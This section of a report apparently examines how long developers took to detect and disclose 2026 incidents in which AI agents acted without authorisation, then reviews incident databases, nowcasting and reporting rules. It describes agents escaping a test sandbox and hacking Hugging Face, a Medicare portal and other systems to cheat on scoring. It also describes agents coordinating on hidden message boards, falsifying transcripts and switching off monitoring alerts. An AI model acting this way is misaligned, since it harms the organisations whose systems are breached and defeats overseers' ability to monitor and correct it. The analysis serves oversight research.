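An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as a web browser, and an agent incident is a case in which it does something nobody authorised. In 2026 agents broke into several organisations' computers. The agents' developers took between nine days and about four months to find out, although their own systems had recorded nearly everything the agents did. Glitch tokens, by contrast, stayed hidden because hardly anyone typed them.

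Most of these agents were in tests or training, not in released products, so the intervals in this section start at the unauthorised action instead of a release date. Time to detection runs from the action until the developer knew its own agent was responsible, and time to disclosure runs from then until the public knew.

### Nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion

Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an isolated test environment. A few days later, on 11 July 2026, they entered the systems that run the live site of Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data, and they stayed until 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

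Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort its security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, from several alerts taken together. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it blamed an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

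According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

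A Reuters investigation, summarised in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI understood its role only after reading Hugging Face's post. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. Even by OpenAI's account, the 19 July alert concerned something the agents did six days after the intrusion ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the intrusion only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

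OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to the same kind of hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weakness, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand how significant the message board was. It concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

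The discovery latency therefore depends on which failure is timed. The public learned of OpenAI's part in the intrusion ten days after it began. But on 12 May an agent had left the first note asking other agents for help, and OpenAI first described this behaviour publicly 85 days later, at a security conference on 5 August. With Bing Chat, too, a dramatic episode became public quickly and drew attention to an earlier, milder one.

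The full list of victims took longer to emerge too. During the attack, agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported this on 28 July, after Modal's chief technology officer confirmed it.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June (18 June in the United States). It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

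Nobody is known to have noticed the break-in at the time. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of it only in August. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company had begun that review after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

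OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It sent an email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September. In the meantime, OpenAI had published accounts of six other agent incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

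Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he called the company's response "not good enough" and agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the email. He had some reason to agree, since this makes OpenAI's email look valuable, but Services Australia had shown no sign of noticing the break-in in 83 days.

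OpenAI was only partly responsible for the last two weeks of the delay. Services Australia needed five days to confirm the weakness, and its security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A month's silence is also not unusual for a data breach. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency had reported to Australia's privacy regulator. In 71% of them, the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after becoming aware of it. The comparison is rough, because those reports went to a regulator and OpenAI's email went to the organisation it had affected.

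### Tests connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises in which they hack a practice target. PBS dates the earliest incidents to April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

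According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. Reading 1,000 runs at random would have given only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and reading a tenth of the runs would have raised the chance to 47%. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these incidents, but a search of every run found them within nine days.

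Irregular had a similar problem with an OpenAI model. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's explanation, which was public by 5 August. A practice target's invented name happened to match a real website's address, and the test was connected to the internet by mistake. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Someone reading the log might also have missed the error, because the run would have looked like a success unless they checked who owned the site.

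In another case, outsiders noticed the agents but did not at first know whose they were. OpenAI agents had been using a German wiki, DseWiki, as a message board. Its moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then posted a workaround for the others (Fortune, 2026). Reuters reported the episode in early September, and OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Outside researchers found that the activity had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, and inferred that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If so, part of the delay was in disclosing the activity rather than finding it, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

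There are also reports that a Google Gemini model took unauthorised actions in a test in May, and that this was confirmed around 19 September. The table below omits this case because its dates are less certain than the others.

### Separating detection from disclosure

| Incident | Action | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public knew | Days to detection | Days from detection to disclosure |
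|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 | At least 43 |
| Anthropic models, earliest incident | April | 21–30 July | | 30 July | 82–120 | Up to 9 |
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | By June | | | Early September | | |

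The victim found the Hugging Face intrusion, and moderators found the agents' pages on the wiki. Anthropic and OpenAI found the other two cases by reviewing logs. Disclosure was quick in two of the three cases with known dates, but in the Medicare case it took almost as long as detection, or longer.

These cases are linked because Hugging Face's discovery exposed OpenAI's agents, which led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. The long delays in finding the Medicare and Anthropic incidents mostly reflect how long before July they happened, so they are poor evidence of how hard the incidents were to find. The same searches would have found a January break-in after six months or more, and an early July break-in within weeks. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, both companies might not have searched those records until much later.

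The table also leaves out incidents that nobody has found or published. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised agent activity and was still conducting its review, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Some of those organisations presumably know about incidents that are not public.

### Why mass use did not help

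There were many exposures. The July tests alone involved at least tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI's later review covered billions of runs. But the chance of a report, q in the waiting-time formula, was close to zero because no user was watching. People threatened by Bing Chat were reading its replies, whereas no customer was using the agents in OpenAI's test runs, and ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users had no access to the unreleased research model that did most of the hacking.

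The developer or its contractor held the records, and each victim could see only what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to skybrian's summary in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, but on 16 July it still could not tell who was behind them. A small wiki or an old government portal is less likely than Hugging Face to have intrusion-detection software, so if an agent breaks into a poorly monitored site, both the site and the developer or contractor may fail to notice.

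Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, which produced too much data for employees to monitor each one in real time. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring" and that he was not sure why the leading laboratories did not do it.

OpenAI's technical report says that the safeguards in the company's released products would have flagged the July behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, a released agent may be caught sooner than one being tested, because software checks its actions rather than because it has many users.

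When developers find incidents by reading logs, the delay depends mainly on how often they read them. Suppose a developer searches all its logs every 90 days and never misses anything. An incident on a random day then goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, however many agents the developer runs. With a daily search, the average delay is half a day. Running more agents causes more incidents, and may lengthen the delay if reviewers fall behind.

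### Neither comparison fits a single recorded act

Software vulnerability lifetimes are comparable to one part of these incidents, the time a latent flaw goes undiscovered. The mistaken internet connection in Anthropic's tests and the weakness in the Medicare portal were both latent flaws. The agents found such flaws themselves, sometimes within hours, but people took much longer to find out what the agents had done with them.

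A software vulnerability stays in the code until someone repairs it, so a researcher can find it years later by examining the program and confirm it by triggering it again. An agent's break-in is over once the agent leaves, and only a record of it can show that it happened. Examining the portal's code, even with better search tools, can reveal the weakness but not that an agent used it in June. Running the same model again might not help either, since it may behave differently the second time.

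Drug surveillance has a different limitation, because it depends on many cases of the same harm. The Medicare break-in happened only once, so monitoring more patients or users would not have revealed it. Proving it required no control group, because a single log recorded what the agent did.

In both the rofecoxib and OpenAI cases, someone had seen part of the problem and had not treated it as urgent. Merck and the FDA had the VIGOR results for years before the drug came off the market, and OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July before its agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's delay was far shorter, about two weeks from the first alert, but the agents needed only a few days to do the damage.

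### How much complete logs help

A defender of the developers could reasonably argue that old failures are much easier to find here than in medicine, because the evidence is already on file. Anthropic needed at most nine days to find six runs among 141,006, some of them three months old. Months after the Medicare break-in, its time was known to within an hour. Medical records could not show with the same certainty that rofecoxib caused a particular patient's heart attack.

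Anthropic's search was unusually simple, though, because its target was fairly definite. It looked for models that had reached the internet from places where that should have been impossible. A search for everything an agent should not have done is much harder, as with the automated audits of chatbots described earlier, and it also produces false alarms. If a search of a billion runs wrongly flagged one in 100,000, people would have 10,000 harmless runs to check.

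The broader search is expensive. OpenAI said publicly that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, using around 7,000 specialised processors to go through about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. At that rate, 90 days would cost more than $45 million. A large developer can afford this after a scandal, but it may be reluctant to pay for it every quarter when nothing seems to be wrong.

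Reviewers also rely on AI to do much of the reading. For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigation covered about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a chart. METR found no case of the agents misleading the investigators, but could not rule it out.

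METR also found that most of the transcripts lacked small pieces and that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The falsified parts it found were small experiments and obvious to a reader, so they probably did not change the overall picture, but a more successful attempt would be harder to notice. In October, IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had weakened or switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

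Records can also be lost through ordinary mistakes. In November 2025, a configuration error caused OpenAI to lose some entries from the audit logs it provides to business customers. Its alarms did not catch the loss, and OpenAI did not know about it for about three months. It opened an investigation on 19 February 2026, after customers had complained. These were not logs of agent tests, but a search of them would have missed any activity recorded in the lost entries.

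Complete logs make it much easier to establish what happened once someone looks, but they do little to make anyone look sooner. Evidence of a common drug side effect grows each year as more cases occur, even if people ignore it, whereas an unread log of one break-in contains no more evidence after a year than on the first day, and the developer may no longer have it. Outsiders cannot make up for a developer's lack of interest, because they need its permission to read the log. METR's investigators had that permission, but OpenAI limited the review to 26 June–13 July, which excluded the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

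## What incident databases and reporting rules show about delay

The AI failures described so far are mostly well known, and people may have found them unusually quickly. AI incident databases cover many more cases. In one collection of 9,001 incidents, the median gap between the start of a harm and its date in the public record is 117 days. That is much longer than the public took to learn of Bing Chat's hostile replies, but much shorter than the usual wait for a drug's first safety action. However, fewer than half of the incidents have a known starting date.

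### When the harm began

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines records from January 2016 to September 2026 in three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A language model read each record and the articles cited in it, and noted when the harm began if the sources gave a date. The sources gave one for 4,276 incidents. The other 4,725 had only a record date, which is the date under which the database lists the incident.

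Among incidents with both dates, a quarter of the harms were on record within 5 days, while another quarter took 485 days (about 16 months) or more. The median of 117 days describes neither group well.

The median of 117 days is also only a rough measure of discovery latency. The record date may differ from the day the public first heard of the incident, and a harm may start later than the product's release. When sources gave only the year a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues used 1 January, which makes the gap about six months too long on average. Recent harms bias the median downward, because they can be in the collection only if someone recorded them quickly. The missing start dates probably matter more. A journalist can easily date a car crash, but may never learn when a recruitment program began to favour men. If slow harms are harder to date, the true median is longer than 117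 days.

The choice of date can change a study's conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 of the incidents to filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to see whether companies had warned investors about a kind of risk before it caused harm. When they used record dates throughout, another 106 incidents appeared to have come after a warning, even though the companies had issued those warnings after the harm began.

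The companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings, so filings are a poor place to look for news of AI failures. The percentage doesn't measure the share of failures that companies discover, because a company may find a failure first and say nothing, or announce it in a blog post. The 1,901 incidents also exclude those involving only private companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which published several of the accounts in the previous section.

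Problems with their own products also don't usually prompt companies to start warning investors about AI risks. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company beginning to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common subject.

### Car crashes in the press and in state records

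A second study measured the delay for a single technology. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, examined 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved autonomous vehicles, from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. They fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, with a parameter μ of 2.84, and the median of such a curve is

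e^μ = e^2.84 ≈ 17 days

The typical report therefore came within a few weeks, and a few very late ones raised the average. The 75 incidents led to 565 reports, some presumably about later lawsuits or investigations. If the average includes those, it overstates how long the public waited to hear about a crash.

For deepfakes, the median delay after 2021 was one day. This may partly reflect how people date such incidents. If nobody knows when a scam using a faked video began, the only date available is that of the news story.

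California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days, so its records can be used to check incident data drawn from the press. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's records with a press-based database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

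Delay is not the main reason the press counts don't match the state's collision counts, because moving the press counts back by a few months does not align the two. The best shift, of two months, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Journalists also respond to events that make crashes less likely. When the robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in the press record rose.

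The comparison is somewhat unfair to the press. The counts would have differed even if reporters had covered every Californian collision on the day it happened, because the database includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human driver supervising, and the state's records of autonomous testing cover neither.

### Correcting for reports still to come

Recent months tend to look quiet in an incident database because many reports have not arrived yet. Public-health agencies have the same problem with disease counts and correct it with a method called nowcasting. Analysts use older incidents to work out what share had reached the database after one month, two months, and so on. They then divide each recent count by the share they expect to have arrived by now. The figures below are invented.

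| When the incidents happened | Recorded so far | Share expected by now | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| Three months ago | 13 | 65% | 20 |
| Last month | 8 | 40% | 20 |

The recorded counts fall by half, which looks like a great improvement in safety. The corrected counts show no change.

The method assumes that delays stay the same. If journalists lose interest in a technology and take longer to report its failures, analysts will overestimate the share of reports that have already arrived and correct the counts by too little. Analysts also have to decide how far back to correct. Abraham and colleagues adjusted only the latest six months for vehicles, but their fitted curve implies that about 18% of reports take longer than that to arrive.

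Nowcasting also estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive, so it misses collisions that journalists never cover. The Californian records suggest there are many of these.

### What the databases miss

Mengesha and colleagues add two steps for databases to the four that lead from an occurrence to a public report. The database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. They judge that failures are most likely to get through all six steps if they are sudden and dramatic, obviously involve AI, and harm English-speaking people who complain publicly. They give a moderate chance to a biased algorithm that someone challenges in court, and the lowest chance to slow harms spread over many people. Their example of a slow harm is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that gives lower scores to residents of certain postcodes. No journalist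 investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having described the pattern.

How each database gathers reports adds further bias. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom send in news they happen to have read. A group of 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends heavily on what they read. The OECD's monitor gathers news automatically and groups articles in four-day windows, so it may count a story as a new incident if newspapers return to it months later. Famous failures can therefore appear several times, and obscure ones can be missed.

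Mengesha and colleagues' example of chatbots and self-harm shows how large the gap between recorded and actual incidents can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for bad replies to people with suicidal thoughts and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then used OpenAI's published percentages and estimates of chatbot use to work out that Americans had about 2.4 million conversations with such replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

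Those estimates are probably much too high, because they rely on failure rates from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Even if they are a thousand times too high, the database contains hardly any of the individual cases.

The number of matching database entries rose sixfold in a year. The researchers estimate that conversations in which Americans sought support about suicide or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, while the share with a bad answer fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, although each such conversation may have been getting safer.

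### Failures that set off no alert

Companies can monitor their own systems rather than wait for press reports. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert went off, and people learned of the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Incidents with no alert | Median time to detection |
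|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as an overloaded server | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Drift in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves are faulty | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

Bajaj reports that detection can take from a few minutes for infrastructure failures to months for faulty evaluations. Infrastructure failures are easier to detect because an overloaded server returns error messages that software can count, whereas an invented legal citation triggers no error and arrives as quickly as a real one. In March 2023, developers whose monitoring had not raised an alert compared notes on a forum and discovered that GPT-4's behaviour had begun to change about a week earlier.

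The numbers are much less reliable than the order. The sample is small, and one author hand-picked and labelled the cases. Most of the incidents became public because they did serious harm, so the sample leaves out failures that an alert caught early enough to prevent serious harm, which makes the share without an alert look too large. Evaluation failures also count as silent by definition, and without them the share falls to 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample also includes Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999 and is not AI in the usual sense.

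A second engineer categorized 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. This supports the categories, but it does not show that the sample is representative or that the detection times are correct.

### Reporting harms, as in medicine

Several proposals would copy the institutions that handle drug side effects. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (Gailmard et al., 2025) recommends that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems after release. This would mainly shorten the time between the first scattered cases and someone recognizing that they are related. A psychiatrist, a teacher and a worried parent may each know one person whose delusions got worse during heavy chatbot use. An office that receives all three reports might notice a pattern that none of them could see from a single case.

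Even with a central reporting office, most cases would probably still go unreported, as they do in medicine. People cannot report a harm that they do not connect with AI. For example, a job applicant who never learned that software had rejected her would be unlikely to report it. For a harm that is already common without AI, reports alone would not show how much of it AI caused.

The European Union has made some reports compulsory. Article 73 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires a provider to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without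 undue delay".

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

These deadlines run from the moment a provider knows about the incident, so they speed up reporting but not detection. Under a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare break-in by 27 August 2026, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency, but the limit would have given it no more reason to search its logs in June. California's ten-day rule works well for collisions because a company usually knows at once when its car has hit something.

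The European rules may not make failures public any sooner either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. They also note that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. New state laws in California and New York don't require incident reports to be published either. These laws apply to only a few developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

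Slow harms are also less likely to be reported because Article 73 requires a report only when there is a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT and suicide, the two sides dispute that link. A company that sincerely believes its product did not contribute to a death may conclude that it has nothing to report.

### Reporting flaws, as in software

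Under the software approach, people can report flaws before anyone is harmed. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose that outside researchers report flaws in AI systems much as they report security vulnerabilities. Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules, and companies would promise not to take legal action against those who did. Companies would also run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws.

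A standard reporting form would shorten the time between noticing a flaw and telling someone who understands it. The complaint from India about Bing Chat, made eleven weeks before the launch, did not reach such a person. Legal protection and payment for researchers would shorten the time before anyone looks for a flaw. Some researchers may avoid testing a model because they fear a lawsuit or a blocked account, and others may find a flaw and not report it.

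Longpre and colleagues also want a way to pass reports on to every company that a flaw may affect, because several companies' models can have the same flaw. Suppose that five companies share a flaw, and that each would independently take 100 days on average to find it, with the same chance every day. The first discovery would come after 20 days on average, and the last after about 228. If the first company told the others immediately, all five would know after 20 days on average. However, more people would know about the flaw before everyone had fixed it, as happened with Heartbleed.

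Flaw reporting works best for faults that an outsider can reproduce. A researcher can send a company the exact prompt that makes its model give dangerous instructions. The researcher could not quickly show that months of flattery from a model make psychosis worse, or find a break-in recorded only in a developer's private logs.

More reports also mean more work for the people who receive them. Software maintainers already have a backlog of flaws found by AI search. AI companies have more money than most volunteer maintainers, but they would have to judge vaguer complaints. A bounty programme that attracts thousands of reports could make an important one harder to find, unless the company pays enough people to read them.
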